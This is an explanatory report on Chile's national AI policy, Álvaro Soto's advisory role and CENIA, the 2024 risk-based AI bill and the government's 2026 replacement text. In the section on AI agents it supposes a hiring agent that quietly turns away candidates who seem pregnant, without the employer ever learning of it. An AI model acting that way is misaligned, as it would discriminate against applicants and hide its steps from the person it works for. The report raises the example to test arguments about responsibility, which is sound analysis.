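# Álvaro Soto on Chile's national AI policy and proposed AI law

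## Soto's part in Chile's national AI policy

Álvaro Soto is a Chilean computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and robotics at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. From 2021 until some time in 2026 he directed the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a publicly funded research centre. He also sat on the two expert committees that advised the government on its National AI Policy, one for the original 2021 version and one for the 2024 update. The policy sets goals for ministries. It places no duties on companies, but a separate AI bill that the government sent to Congress in May 2024 would.

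Soto has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, specializing in AI and cognitive robotics, and is now an associate professor, according to *Álvaro Soto*, a speaker biography from RedCLARA, the association that links Latin America's academic computer networks. He also co-founded Zippedi, a robotics company that won a national innovation prize in 2018. His researcher profile at ANID, Chile's National Agency for Research and Development, lists Zippedi as the main spin-off.

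Soto no longer runs CENIA. Silva (2026), in *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA y fundador de Zippedi*, introduced him as its director in early June 2026. On 30 October, Zecchetto (2026), in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*, described the plans of the new director, Pablo Barceló. The handover happened between those dates, so Soto was still director when he gave the interviews up to June.

### What a policy can do without a law

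President Sebastián Piñera's government adopted the policy by supreme decree in September 2021, without a vote in Congress. The official gazette published the text, the science ministry's (Ministerio de Ciencia) *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), that December. The decree rests partly on article 32, number 6, of the Constitution, which lets the president make rules on matters that the Constitution does not reserve to statute.

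A government can use a policy like this to set targets for its ministries, steer scholarships and research money, change how the state buys software, and commit itself to drafting bills. It needs a law to ban a use of AI, require private firms to assess their systems for risks, or create new fines. For this reason, the science ministry could only offer in 2021 to advance the pending legislative work on personal data and to borrow from the European Union's data protection rules.

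A new government can also easily set a policy aside. The 2021 policy has a ten-year horizon, and the 2024 update kept its end date of 2031. But Arriaza (2026) reported in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030 y prepara nuevo proyecto* that by August 2026 the ministry had set six priorities for 2026–2030 and was preparing a new AI bill. Ximena Lincolao, the minister by then, said that Chile had to create with AI and not just consume it, which is close to the aim of the 2021 policy.

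### The 2021 policy

Work on the policy began in 2019, when the science ministry was new. Officials compared other countries' strategies and found more than 30 AI projects under way or in design across Chile's public services. Piñera then asked the ministry for a policy and an action plan. In September 2019 the ministry convened a committee of 12 experts, which was joined by two academics who had led the writing of a Senate report on the same subject.

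The ministry then consulted widely. According to the published policy, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, more than 1,300 people answered an open call and 400 met in regional working groups. The ministry also ran 15 webinars, for which it reports an audience of 5,300 in the document's summary and 6,600 in its body. Between December 2020 and January 2021, 209 people and organisations commented on a draft, and 87.2% of them agreed with its general objective. These respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of what Chileans at large thought.

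The goal was for Chile, by 2031, to be above the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to be the most advanced country in AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The ministry divided the work into three axes.

The first, "enabling factors", covers trained people, infrastructure and data. The ministry cited an estimate that Chile was short of roughly 65,000 digital professionals a year. The country had about one person in research and development for every thousand workers, an eighth of the OECD average. The ministry promised to change the school curriculum to teach children the skills needed to develop AI, to raise the number of people with master's degrees and doctorates in AI to at least the OECD average, and to expand the country's capacity to store and process data.

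The second axis, "Development and adoption", covers who builds AI and who uses it. A government survey had found that only 2.2% of firms used data analysis. Chile had no indicators of AI's effect on productivity, so the ministry promised to create some. It also promised to support joint projects between universities and industry, and planned to modernise public procurement so that agencies could buy AI systems competently, with incentives to choose Chilean ones.

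The third axis was called "ethics, legal and regulatory aspects, and socioeconomic impacts" until the 2024 update shortened the name to "governance and ethics". The ministry committed to reviewing existing rules on the fundamental rights that AI might affect, and to setting algorithmic transparency standards for critical applications. It would also look for the occupations most exposed to automation and help workers move out of them. It said it would explore regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where firms can test new systems under relaxed rules.

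The third axis is less concrete than the first two, which have several targets based on benchmarks, usually the OECD average. Most of the third consists of reviews, guides and recommendations. This was partly deliberate. The Ministerio de Ciencia argued that statutes are rigid and that Chile needed a flexible framework and an ecosystem that was not over-regulated. In 2021, the government's official position on AI was mainly about building capacity, with some caution about legislation.

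### CENIA and its debt to the policy

The government counts CENIA among the policy's most visible results. The ministry lists the centre's creation first among the measures that followed the 2021 text, and the introduction to RedCLARA's 2025 interview *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* also places its origin "within the framework" of the policy. But Soto became director in 2021, and the policy reached the official gazette only in December of that year, so the centre was probably in preparation while the policy was still a draft.

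CENIA gets part of its funding from ANID. The agency's December 2024 fact sheet, *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*, lists it as a "Centro Basal", a type of research centre that receives core funding from ANID over several years. Four universities sponsor the centre: Soto's own, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. By December 2024, CENIA had also signed 12 contracts to transfer its technology to outside users for purposes such as urban monitoring and intelligent assistants.

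Soto described research, technology transfer and outreach as the three pillars of the centre's work in a 2025 interview for TVN, *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*. The state broadcaster's AI site, which carries the interview, names CENIA as its editorial partner, so this was a friendly venue. The centre's five lines of research range from deep learning for vision and language to machine learning based on physics. ANID credits it with more than 150 professionals, over 137 publications in three years, and seminars and workshops that reached 38,000 people, including training for schoolteachers and a course for girls. CENIA also leads the regional language model Latam-GPT and publishes an index of AI in Latin America. Barceló, who has since taken over, was already one of its principal researchers.

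Soto's institution stood to gain from the investment in AI capacity that he argues Chile should make. He advised the government on a policy that calls for more public spending on AI research, training and computing, and then ran a centre that the policy helped to create and that depends partly on such spending. I don't mean to suggest anything improper, and Chile's AI community is small enough that such overlaps are hard to avoid. Aisén Etcheverry headed ANID while she sat on the 2021 committee with Soto. ANID lists María Paz Hermosilla, a specialist in public-sector algorithms who served on both committees, among CENIA's senior researchers.

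### The experts meet again after ChatGPT

Etcheverry became science minister in 2023, and a month later she reconvened the 2021 experts, along with some new members. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and some governments had begun to restrict or regulate such tools. The ministry's account of the meeting, published by the Chilean outlet Mediabanco, lists Soto among the attendees as director of CENIA.

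The group discussed how automation could affect Chilean jobs, how AI might make it harder to tell true from false, and whether to legislate through general principles or more specific laws. They also discussed near-term cybersecurity risks and the case for teaching AI in technical education. According to the ministry, they agreed that AI was hard even for experts to understand, and that Chile should identify and act on the risks while keeping in mind the benefits, such as those in health.

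Etcheverry said that in less than three years the focus had moved from developing the technology to its social implications. She was open to regulation, but first wanted clarity about what Chile was trying to regulate and a careful look at the approaches of the European Union, the United States and China. She closed by saying that fear is tackled with knowledge, a line she credited to one of the experts without naming them. The account contains no quotation from Soto, so the reported consensus is weak evidence of what he argued, though it is decent evidence of what the government took from the meeting.

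### The 2024 update

That change of focus led to the update. The ministry drew on a report from Senate working groups and on an assessment of Chile's readiness for AI under a UNESCO method, in which more than 300 people took part in 2023. It then held an online consultation on the third axis alone, from January to March 2024, with 640 participants. The government launched the updated policy in May 2024, the same month as the AI bill. The approving decree, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), is dated 11 April 2024 but appeared in the official gazette only on 28 January 2025.

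The 2024 policy kept the three axes but changed the overall objective from putting Chile in the global vanguard of AI, as in 2021, to fostering the "ethical and responsible" development and use of AI in the service of a new model of growth. The booklet version, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), marks each added objective as new. Of the 15 objectives marked, 14 fall under governance and ethics. The additions include tools for the ethical use of AI in the state, a review of labour law to protect workers from technological change, renewable energy for AI development, responsible use by children and adolescents, and measures against disinformation and digital violence.

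Some of what the update labels as new was already in the 2021 policy, which had an objective on using AI against climate change, under the second axis, and promised support for displaced workers and training for civil servants. The update often turned an earlier action into a separate objective or moved it to the third axis. These changes still matter because they show where the government wanted ministries to look, but a reader who relies on the labels alone will overestimate how much was missing in 2021.

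The two official texts of the update also word the first objective on regulation differently. In the booklet, it is to build "regulatory certainties", a phrase that dates from 2021. In the gazette, it is to build a "comprehensive regulatory framework", which is a much better fit for the general AI law the government was by then preparing. The gazette text also commits the state to ethical and transparency requirements in public procurement, which it can impose on its suppliers without such a law.

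The first two axes changed less. The Ministerio de Ciencia again described AI adoption as low in both companies and government. It kept the goal of matching the OECD average in AI research. A footnote lists 2.74 for the OECD in 2020 and 0.33 for Chile, which appear to be total research spending as a percentage of GDP. The update also calls for high-performance computers for AI, while the 2021 text referred more generally to storage and processing.

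Accounts from 2024 put the number of actions the government committed to at more than 100, while accounts from 2025 put it at 177. The two figures probably count different documents. The 2021 policy came with an action plan that named responsible bodies and deadlines, whereas the 2024 decree leaves the details to an updated plan to be written "in the future". The decree lists 47 actions under the first two axes, mostly as one-line headings, such as attracting international AI conferences or bringing AI into technical training. With the ten headings of the third axis included, a total of around 100 is plausible for the policy itself, and 177 may be the count from the more detailed plan. This is an inference, and the figures could differ for another reason.

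### What Soto did on the two committees

The 2021 document lists Soto as one of 12 committee members, with his university post but no mention of CENIA. The committee's task was to support work on the policy's base document. The credits name a separate drafting and editing team, which does not include him. In 2024 the ministry lists him as director of CENIA and one of 11 committee members, eight of whom served on the first committee. The decree's chronology describes the committee's contribution as "review and suggestions" and dates it to 2023, before the public consultation on the third axis.

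Soto may have influenced the update as much through CENIA, the centre he directs, as through his advisory seat. The Ministerio de Ciencia described Chile's strengths and gaps using nine findings from CENIA's regional index, including that the country has good connectivity but lacks "sovereign" high-performance computing for AI.

Soto seems to have made no public comment on the text of either version. The ministry credits the committee members as a group, without saying who proposed or opposed what. The passages on sandboxes, over-regulation and a comprehensive legal framework are the government's positions, and Soto's name in the credits does not show that he agrees with them.

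## The AI bill and the government's replacement text

President Gabriel Boric's government sent its AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. The bill takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Aisén Etcheverry, then the science minister, illustrated this by saying that an algorithm meant to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music (quoted in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley*, 2024). On 4 December 2026 the government of José Antonio Kast, Boric's successor, filed an amendment that would replace the whole text with a looser one, but neither version is law.

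### Four levels of risk

*Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) contains the bill and the president's reasons for it. The bill sets fines in UTM, a unit that Chile adjusts monthly for inflation. In December 2026 one UTM was worth 72,802 pesos, or about US$71.

| Level | Example | Main rule | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Building a face-recognition database from images scraped off the internet | Ban | 20,000 UTM (US$1.4 million) |
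| High | Ranking job applicants (probably) | Seven sets of duties | 10,000 UTM (US$0.7 million) |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (US$0.35 million) |
| No evident risk | Recommending music | General principles | None |

The bill bans seven uses of AI. Besides face scraping, these are subliminal manipulation that causes harm, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, discriminatory sorting by sensitive biometric data, social scoring, real-time biometric identification in public places, and inferring people's emotions at work, in schools, in criminal justice or at borders. A wide exemption would still let police and prosecutors use biometric identification against anything more serious than a petty offence.

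High-risk uses are those with a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. The bill allows them if the system has risk assessments throughout its life, controls on its training data, technical documentation, logs, output that its operators can interpret, supervision by trained people, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. If a system does not meet these requirements, the operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it.

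The duty for limited-risk systems is weaker. Providers and users must "endeavour" (*procurar*) to make clear that people are dealing with a machine, so it could be hard to fine a firm that had made some effort. Eight general principles, including human oversight and non-discrimination, apply at every risk level, but the bill sets no fine for breaching them.

### Who has to comply, and who checks

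The bill covers state bodies as well as companies. It applies to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to "implementers", who use one for anything beyond private purposes. It also applies to importers, distributors and local representatives. Foreign providers and implementers have to comply if someone uses their system's output in Chile. The bill exempts military systems, research before launch (though not tests in real conditions), and open-source components that are not part of a high-risk system.

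Each company would classify its own systems against a list of risks, according to the government's announcement, which Semanario Local reprinted. No official would have to approve a system before launch. But the bill lists only the banned uses. The science ministry would list the high-risk and limited-risk systems later, in a regulation, after a proposal from a technical council of officials, academics, industry and civil society.

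The law could take effect well before the regulation is due. The ministry would have 12 months to issue the regulation, while the law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication. A transitional clause seems meant to postpone the rules that depend on the lists, but it refers to a regulation under article 25, which covers fines, rather than article 30, which covers the lists. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would matter to a company trying to work out its obligations.

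The Agency for the Protection of Personal Data would enforce the law. The government chose it because AI systems depend on data, although Congress had not yet created the agency when it received the bill. The agency could demand information, question managers, rule on complaints and impose fines. Companies could challenge its decisions in court.

The bill also lets any state body open a regulatory sandbox in its own field. A company that agreed on a testing plan with that body and followed it in good faith would be exempt from fines, but would still have to pay for any damage it caused to others. Smaller companies would get training and, where budgets allowed, priority access. The rules for high-risk systems could also be lighter for them. June slides on the bill, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), present sandboxes as an advantage for start-ups,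 which could learn without facing sanctions. But the offer is modest, because the bill does not require any state body to open a sandbox.

### What comes from Europe

The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which the government named as a model, also has four risk levels. Most of the Chilean bans and high-risk duties have close European equivalents, as does the rule that foreign providers must comply when people use their systems' output in Chile.

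Chile's bill differs from the EU AI Act mostly in how the rules would work in practice. The EU AI Act lists high-risk areas, including recruitment, in an annex, while Chile would leave its list to the ministry. This would make the list easier to update but harder for companies to predict. European fines for banned uses go up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whereas Chile's maximum of US$1.4 million would hardly affect a large foreign vendor. The European ban on real-time face recognition in public is aimed at the police, with narrow exceptions, while the Chilean ban exempts the police.

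*Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a Universidad Católica study by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), points out that the EU AI Act also requires several checks before a high-risk system reaches the market. Unlike the 2024 Chilean bill, the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, with extra duties for the models trained with the most computing power.

### A hiring tool under the 2024 bill

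If an employer in Santiago bought a foreign tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, the tool would probably be high-risk, because a biased ranking can violate people's right to equal treatment. The ministry's list would have to settle this, but CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) names employment among the areas with stricter duties.

The foreign vendor is the provider. It would have to comply even if it has no office in Chile, because the employer uses the rankings there. Most of the high-risk duties concern design, so in practice they would fall on the vendor. It would need to control the quality of the training data, document how the tool works, build in logging, and design the tool so that a trained recruiter can supervise it. If a Chilean reseller brought the tool in under the vendor's brand, the reseller would be an importer and have to comply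 too.

As the implementer, the employer would have to monitor the tool, document that monitoring, and switch the tool off if it broke the rules. The bill counts a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident. If the tool discriminated against candidates, the employer or the vendor would have to notify them within 72 hours of finding out.

It is less clear who would pay a fine. The article on high-risk duties sets requirements for a system but does not assign each one to a particular operator. The list of breaches that carry fines does not include the employer's failure in its duty to monitor the tool.

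The largest fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be 10,000 UTM, about 728 million pesos or US$0.7 million. The often-cited maximum of 20,000 UTM, about 1,456 million pesos or US$1.4 million, is only for banned uses. The hiring tool could become a banned use if it guessed candidates' emotions from video interviews, because the bill bans inferring emotions in workplaces, though it may depend on whether a job interview counts. Scoring candidates' personalities might also be banned as social scoring, which the bill defines to include rating people by inferred personality traits in a way that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. A candidate rejected for a low personality score could argue that they had been treated this way.

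The candidate could complain to the data agency or sue for compensation. When setting a fine, the agency would consider the company's size, the number of people affected and any efforts to limit the damage, so a small employer would be unlikely to face the maximum.

### From the Chamber to the Senate

Congress was already discussing AI when the government's bill arrived. Eight deputies, from parties that included the Communists and the Christian Democrats, had filed their own bill on 24 April 2023, according to Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica y las tecnologías conexas* (2023), a legislative fact sheet from the Universidad Católica's medical faculty. The text of their bill, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), also drew on the European proposal but was stricter than the government's later bill.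 It would have required a national AI commission to evaluate and authorise systems in advance.

The Chamber had merged the two bills by 1 August 2024, according to Pulso Legislativo FADMED's updated fact sheet of that date, *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024). The merged bill adopted the government's approach and dropped prior authorisation. The Chamber's science committee approved it in May 2025. The June 2025 slides list the recommendations of Soto's advisory committee on the updated AI policy among the bill's inputs, but don't attribute any of them to him.

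The full Chamber passed the bill on 13 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft law on AI regulation*. By then the government had proposed amendments five times. Amunátegui and colleagues describe the version that reached the Senate as much shorter, with 18 permanent articles instead of the original 31 and no technical council. It kept the four levels but defined high-risk uses more narrowly, by their threat to fundamental rights. The hiring tool would probably still count as high-risk, since discrimination is a fundamental rights issue.

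Kast took office in March 2026, and by August his government was preparing a replacement for the AI bill. The Senate's science committee waited for the new text, but it had not arrived by early November, so the committee voted on the existing bill. CNN Chile reports that the senators unanimously approved the bill in general, meaning that they agreed to legislate on the subject, and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The vote is weak evidence of support for the risk-based model, because the senators knew that the government wanted to rewrite the bill.

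### The replacement text

The government filed its amendment on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as a framework law meant to enable the development, use and adoption of AI. It requires no prior authorisation, focuses heavily on the state, and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, said the amendment enshrines the freedom to innovate.

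Like the Boric bill, the replacement text does not require prior authorisation; only the 2023 members' bill did. The change in sanctions and what happens to the four risk levels are more important. In October, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing a more flexible text with no risk categories.

Under the new approach, the Santiago employer could still buy and use the same hiring tool without asking anyone. If the tool turned out to be biased, there would be no separate AI fine, so the AI bill's limits of 10,000 and 20,000 UTM would not apply. The maximum fine would depend on which other law the employer or vendor had broken. This would most likely be the data protection law if someone had misused applicants' data, or the anti-discrimination law if the ranking had disadvantaged a protected group. A ministry that used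 the tool to hire civil servants would probably face more obligations under the AI law than a private employer, because the amendment focuses on the state.

A tax benefit caused a dispute inside the government before the filing. Lincolao's draft offered technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation, which normally lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment from its taxable income at once instead of over several years, so the state collects the revenue later. According to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), the draft drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the ministry that handles relations with Congress, and the president's own advisers. The benefit's cost to the treasury was one of the main complaints. Olmos and Rivera report that tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works would be left for debate. The 2024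 bill would have allowed the statistical analysis of lawfully published works without permission or payment, as long as this was not a cover for exploiting them.

The Senate still has to vote on the amendment. If it adopts the new text, the bill must go back to the Chamber, which passed the risk-based version a year earlier.

### Objections to the risk-based bill

Two law professors and a member of the mathematics faculty at Soto's university have published the most detailed case against the bill. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a framework law for AI makes as little sense as one for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot raises questions of consumer law when it answers customers and of medical liability when it helps with surgery. The three would instead amend each sector's laws and have existing regulators enforce them. Their priorities include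 consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices.

The chatbot example is a fairly weak argument against this bill, because the bill also classifies AI by its use and could put the two chatbots at different levels. Hiring also fits poorly into the sectoral approach, because it happens in every industry and is not one of the study's priorities.

The authors are more convincing when they say that general-purpose models make it hard to classify risk by function. Suppose the Santiago employer pastes the applications into an ordinary chatbot instead of using the specialised tool. Because the chatbot's developer did not design it for hiring, the employer might be the only one running a high-risk system, even though the employer cannot document the training data or change the design. The 2024 bill defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which might make the developer responsible too, but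 it does not say how to divide the duties in such a case.

The study also objects that advance classification makes innovators bear the costs of uncertainty before they reach the market. The science ministry replies that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that the state would check compliance only afterwards. This is correct but only partly answers the objection, because a company that needs documentation and risk management on launch day has to pay for them earlier, whether or not an official ever looks at them.

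It is also unclear whether Chile could enforce such a law. The Sociable reports that Matías Aránguiz, who co-wrote the study, sees the gap in budget and staff between Chile and the European Union as a major obstacle. The same article reports that the Santiago Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill's rigidity could hurt investment and competitiveness. The study adds that the data agency would get wide new powers without a clear increase in its budget, and that companies might simply not declare that they use AI. These are serious problems, but sectoral regulation also needs experts, and in every regulator. The study partly acknowledges this, saying that Chile has too few trained people to set separate standards for building models in each sector.

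The authors propose common technical standards instead of risk levels. Developers would have to keep traceable records, test their models and check the quality of their data. A company certified under an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would be legally presumed to have taken due care, and the courts would decide who pays for harm. The authors want stricter rules for the state, including an audit before any agency uses AI to allocate benefits. The government's amendment resembles this plan in its focus on the state and its use of sectoral sanctions, but it is still a framework law, which the authors advised against.

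Lincolao's objection is more political. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), she called the Boric bill "incongruous" and too focused on preventing risks and banning things. She prefers the approach of the United States and Singapore. In Gómez's interview *Ximena Lincolao* (2026), she said that fear paralyses and that the choice between innovation and safety is a false dilemma, but she accepted that AI will increase unemployment. Defenders of the 2024 bill can reply that it barely regulates systems with no evident risk. They could also use her own argument that safety and innovation do not conflict, which implies that safety duties should not hold innovation back.

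### Objections to the replacement

The main worry is that the new text will protect people's rights less well. In September, Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts had warned that the challenge was to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

In the hiring example, the 2024 bill requires the vendor to manage the risk of bias and the employer to monitor the tool, even if nobody complains. If the replacement contains no similar duties for private firms, the law may only matter once a candidate takes action. But candidates often don't know that software ranked them, and they can't easily compare their treatment with that of others. The Universidad Católica study, which favours leaving harm to the courts, acknowledges that digital harms are often spread across many people, each of whom loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

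Amunátegui and colleagues reply that Chile's data protection and anti-discrimination laws already deal with biased systems, so a second set of rules would duplicate them. This is a good answer to the worry that discrimination by software would become legal, but it doesn't help a candidate who can't detect the discrimination. They also propose requiring operators to keep traceable records, which would help more. If an operator broke that duty or destroyed technical evidence, a court could make the operator prove it was not at fault. Job applicants would be much better off under the replacement if senators added a rule like this.

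## What Soto has said about AI risks and rules

Soto seems to have made no public comment on the AI bill, the EU AI Act or the government's replacement text. He has discussed AI risks and regulation more generally, mainly in a 2023 column and a 2025 interview.

### The 2023 column

CENIA published the column in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Soto, in *The revolution of artificial intelligence*, complained that 99.9% of his recent interviews had focused on whether machines will replace us, whether they will have feelings, or whether "that letter" was a tombstone for AI. He probably meant the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He granted that some of these questions were relevant, but wrote that "the fatalistic scenario of us versus machines is far from reality". His argument goes roughly like this:

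1. ChatGPT and similar applications are machines.
2. Machines are tools, and tools have always been at people's disposal.
3. So the picture of humans against machines is wrong. People should ask how to benefit from the tool and how to regulate its misuse.
4. The benefits will be very large.
5. But in their current state these machines can't tell right from wrong, or danger from safety.
6. So AI scientists must learn to understand them in depth and align their behaviour with human values, and the authorities must regulate their negative effects.

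Most of the column is about the fourth step, because Soto wanted to write about the benefits. As a student in the late 1980s, he had depended on his professor, "a kind of divinity", or on obscure books. The internet and Google put knowledge a few clicks away, but searching was often frustrating. Now people could ask a language model instead. He expected such assistants to transform work and education and to greatly accelerate science.

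Soto's argument is weakest where he moves from "machine" to "tool". If a tool is anything people build and own, ChatGPT is a tool, but so is a machine that nobody can control. If a tool must reliably do what its user wants, Soto needs evidence that ChatGPT does, and his own column gives reasons to doubt it. He explains that programmers train a face recogniser on thousands of pictures because they can't explain to a computer what a face is. They can't spell out right and wrong for it either, so they don't fully decide how the system will behave and, unlike the makers of a hammer, have to align it with human values.

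His conclusion is better than this premise and doesn't depend on it. It is also broader than his opening, where he wrote of regulating "potential misuse", because "negative effects" include harm that no user intended. This is the closest Soto has come to a position on regulation. He wanted some, but he didn't say whether it should be a general AI law, changes to existing laws or something less binding.

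### Are AI agents still tools?

Soto was writing about chatbots that mostly answered one message at a time. AI agents now carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. Suppose an employer in Santiago asks an agent to fill a vacancy by Monday. The agent might look up the candidates online, reject the ones who seem to be pregnant, and send out the letters. The employer chose only the goal and might never find out about these steps.

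Soto could reply that the agent is still a tool, because the employer started it, could have restricted its access, and can switch it off. This is a good reason to hold people responsible rather than software, but it doesn't settle which people. The user is nearly always responsible for what happens with a hammer, but an agent's developer trained the system that chose the steps, and the employer may not have known how to prevent the mistake. A rule against misuse wouldn't cover this case, because nobody meant to misuse anything. Soto's call for alignment has held up much better than his premise that AI is a tool.

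AI agents don't prove the "us versus machines" view either, because an agent that discriminates in hiring is not an enemy of humanity. But Soto's claim was about the machines of 2023, so it doesn't establish that later, more independent systems will stay under human control.

Álvarez and Mena (2024) brought together 20 people from universities, companies and the state, including Soto, for *Regulación de IA en Chile*, a study from the Universidad Católica's innovation centre. In this series of discussions, held before the government's bill arrived in May 2024, one participant made the tool argument more bluntly. They asked whether the maker of a kitchen knife should answer for a threat or a killing after selling it, and suggested that the user should. The comparison works for a simple product but badly for a hiring system, whose buyer usually can't inspect the training data that made it biased.

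Álvarez and Mena don't name the person who brought up the knife or the participants who gave any other opinion. The participants disagreed about whether Chile needed an AI law. Many wanted Congress to update the data protection law first. Some preferred ethical principles without binding duties, while others found such principles too abstract to enforce. Regulatory sandboxes had a good deal of support. Soto could have held any of these views. Álvarez and Mena list him as the founder of his robotics company, Zippedi, and not as CENIA's director, so it isn't clear whether his comments would count as academic or private-sector opinion.

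### Work and "cognitive tractors"

Soto took worries about AI more seriously in the interview that RedCLARA published before his keynote at a November 2025 conference in Costa Rica, calling them legitimate when the interviewer brought up opposition to AI. He said that AI could have negative consequences if people managed it badly, and that "we must keep technology under control". He didn't say who should control it or how. He added that technology is a means and that the goal is to improve people's lives.

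Soto named disruption to the labour market as one of his main concerns, and it is the only one he explained. He described AI systems as "cognitive tractors" that are starting to make mental work more efficient, as tractors did for farming when they replaced hoes and rakes. He said many tasks will change, and for him the key question is how to make sure that society as a whole benefits, not just a select few.

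The comparison is useful because it is about tasks, and most jobs mix tasks that AI does well with others that it does badly. It also draws attention to who gains. A tractor let one worker do the job of several, so a farm needed fewer workers, and the owner of the land and the machine could keep much of the extra income.

But the comparison probably understates the problem. Tractors did not replace workers in factories or offices, so people who left the farms could look for jobs there. An AI model can do parts of many office jobs at once, so a bookkeeper who loses work to it may find that customer service is hiring fewer people too. Tractors also spread over decades, partly because each farmer had to buy one, whereas a company can add an AI model to its existing software within weeks. And a tractor needed a driver the whole time it was in the field, while an AI agent can work for hours as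 its user does something else.

Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's manager, has sounded more reassuring. In August 2026, 24horas' *Rodrigo Durán (Cenia)* (2026) quoted him as saying that generative AI could not fully speed up any occupation in Chile. This is Durán's view, not Soto's, but the two are compatible because a technology can leave some work to people and still mean that far fewer are needed, as tractors did on farms.

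Soto didn't propose a remedy in the interview, such as retraining or a tax on the gains. He discussed the subject again with Silva in June 2026. According to Silva's summary, Soto expects the effect on jobs to differ from what companies promise. That could mean more losses than companies admit or less change than they advertise.

### Transparency, adoption and self-awareness

The headline of Soto's December 2025 interview with TVN quotes him saying that using AI in a virtuous way is a challenge. He had told RedCLARA that by "virtuous" he meant AI that improves and empowers society and always serves people. TVN lists computing power, data, adoption and transparency as the challenges he discussed for 2026.

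Transparency has the clearest link to regulation of the items on TVN's list, but the word can mean telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot (which the 2024 bill would require), documenting the training data, or explaining a decision to the person it affects. The list doesn't show which meaning applies, so it is weak evidence that Soto wants a legal duty of transparency.

Soto has been more specific about adoption, telling RedCLARA that organisations sometimes adopt AI just to keep up with trends. He accepted this as a first motive but said they need to go deeper and understand the technology. This advice is for organisations that use AI and doesn't require legislation.

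Silva's profile also suggests that Soto has become more open to one of the questions that annoyed him in 2023, when he complained about being asked whether machines would have feelings. By June 2026 he did not rule out that machines could develop self-awareness, and he expected household robots within five years. His openness to machine self-awareness is consistent with his rejection of "us versus machines", because a self-aware machine need not have feelings or turn against people. But it is in some tension with the idea that machines are simply tools.

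### The harms he names and the ones he leaves out

In these statements Soto names misuse, systems that can't recognise danger or wrongdoing, disruption to work, and benefits that go only to a few. He mentions conflict between humans and machines only to dismiss it. He doesn't mention discrimination, surveillance, privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks or the environmental cost of data centres. These omissions don't show that he thinks those harms are minor, because his column was about benefits and in the interviews he was answering other people's questions.

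Still, his list has little in common with the AI bill's, which is mainly about rights, health and safety. A company that replaced its whole accounts department with software would probably not break any of the bill's rules. The national policy, not the bill, covers retraining and support for displaced workers. Someone who worries mostly about jobs could therefore support the bill, oppose it or consider it irrelevant.

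### How Congress heard the experts

Congress consulted widely before the government sent its bill. According to the science ministry's slides of 31 May 2024, *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the Chamber heard from about 100 experts over eight months on the 2023 members' bill. The slides also describe a Senate working group with five subgroups and more than 100 specialists. Álvarez and Mena count six subgroups and more than 70 participants between September and November 2023, so the two counts may cover different meetings.

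Two of the six subgroups took their subjects from the European risk levels. One discussed unacceptable and high-risk systems, and the other generative AI and limited-risk systems. Part of the Senate's expert work therefore started from the European model months before the government proposed a Chilean version.

Experts typically presented slides to the Chamber's science committee. On 27 September 2023, Acuña, a computer scientist from the Universidad de Santiago, went through the bill's text and suggested improvements (Acuña, 2023, *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial*).

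María Paz Hermosilla, who sat on both policy committees with Soto and listed herself as an associate collaborator of CENIA, spoke on 16 October. In *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile*, Hermosilla (2023) told the deputies to put the reform of the data protection law first. The reform would give people a right to know about automated decisions, object to them and get an explanation. She also wanted organisations to answer for the effects of the AI they use. She said any use that affects people should require statistical fairness measurements, which compare a system's results for different groups. She was partly concerned about the state's own use of AI. A study by her university had found that 80% of the algorithmic systems it detected in public bodies were opaque.

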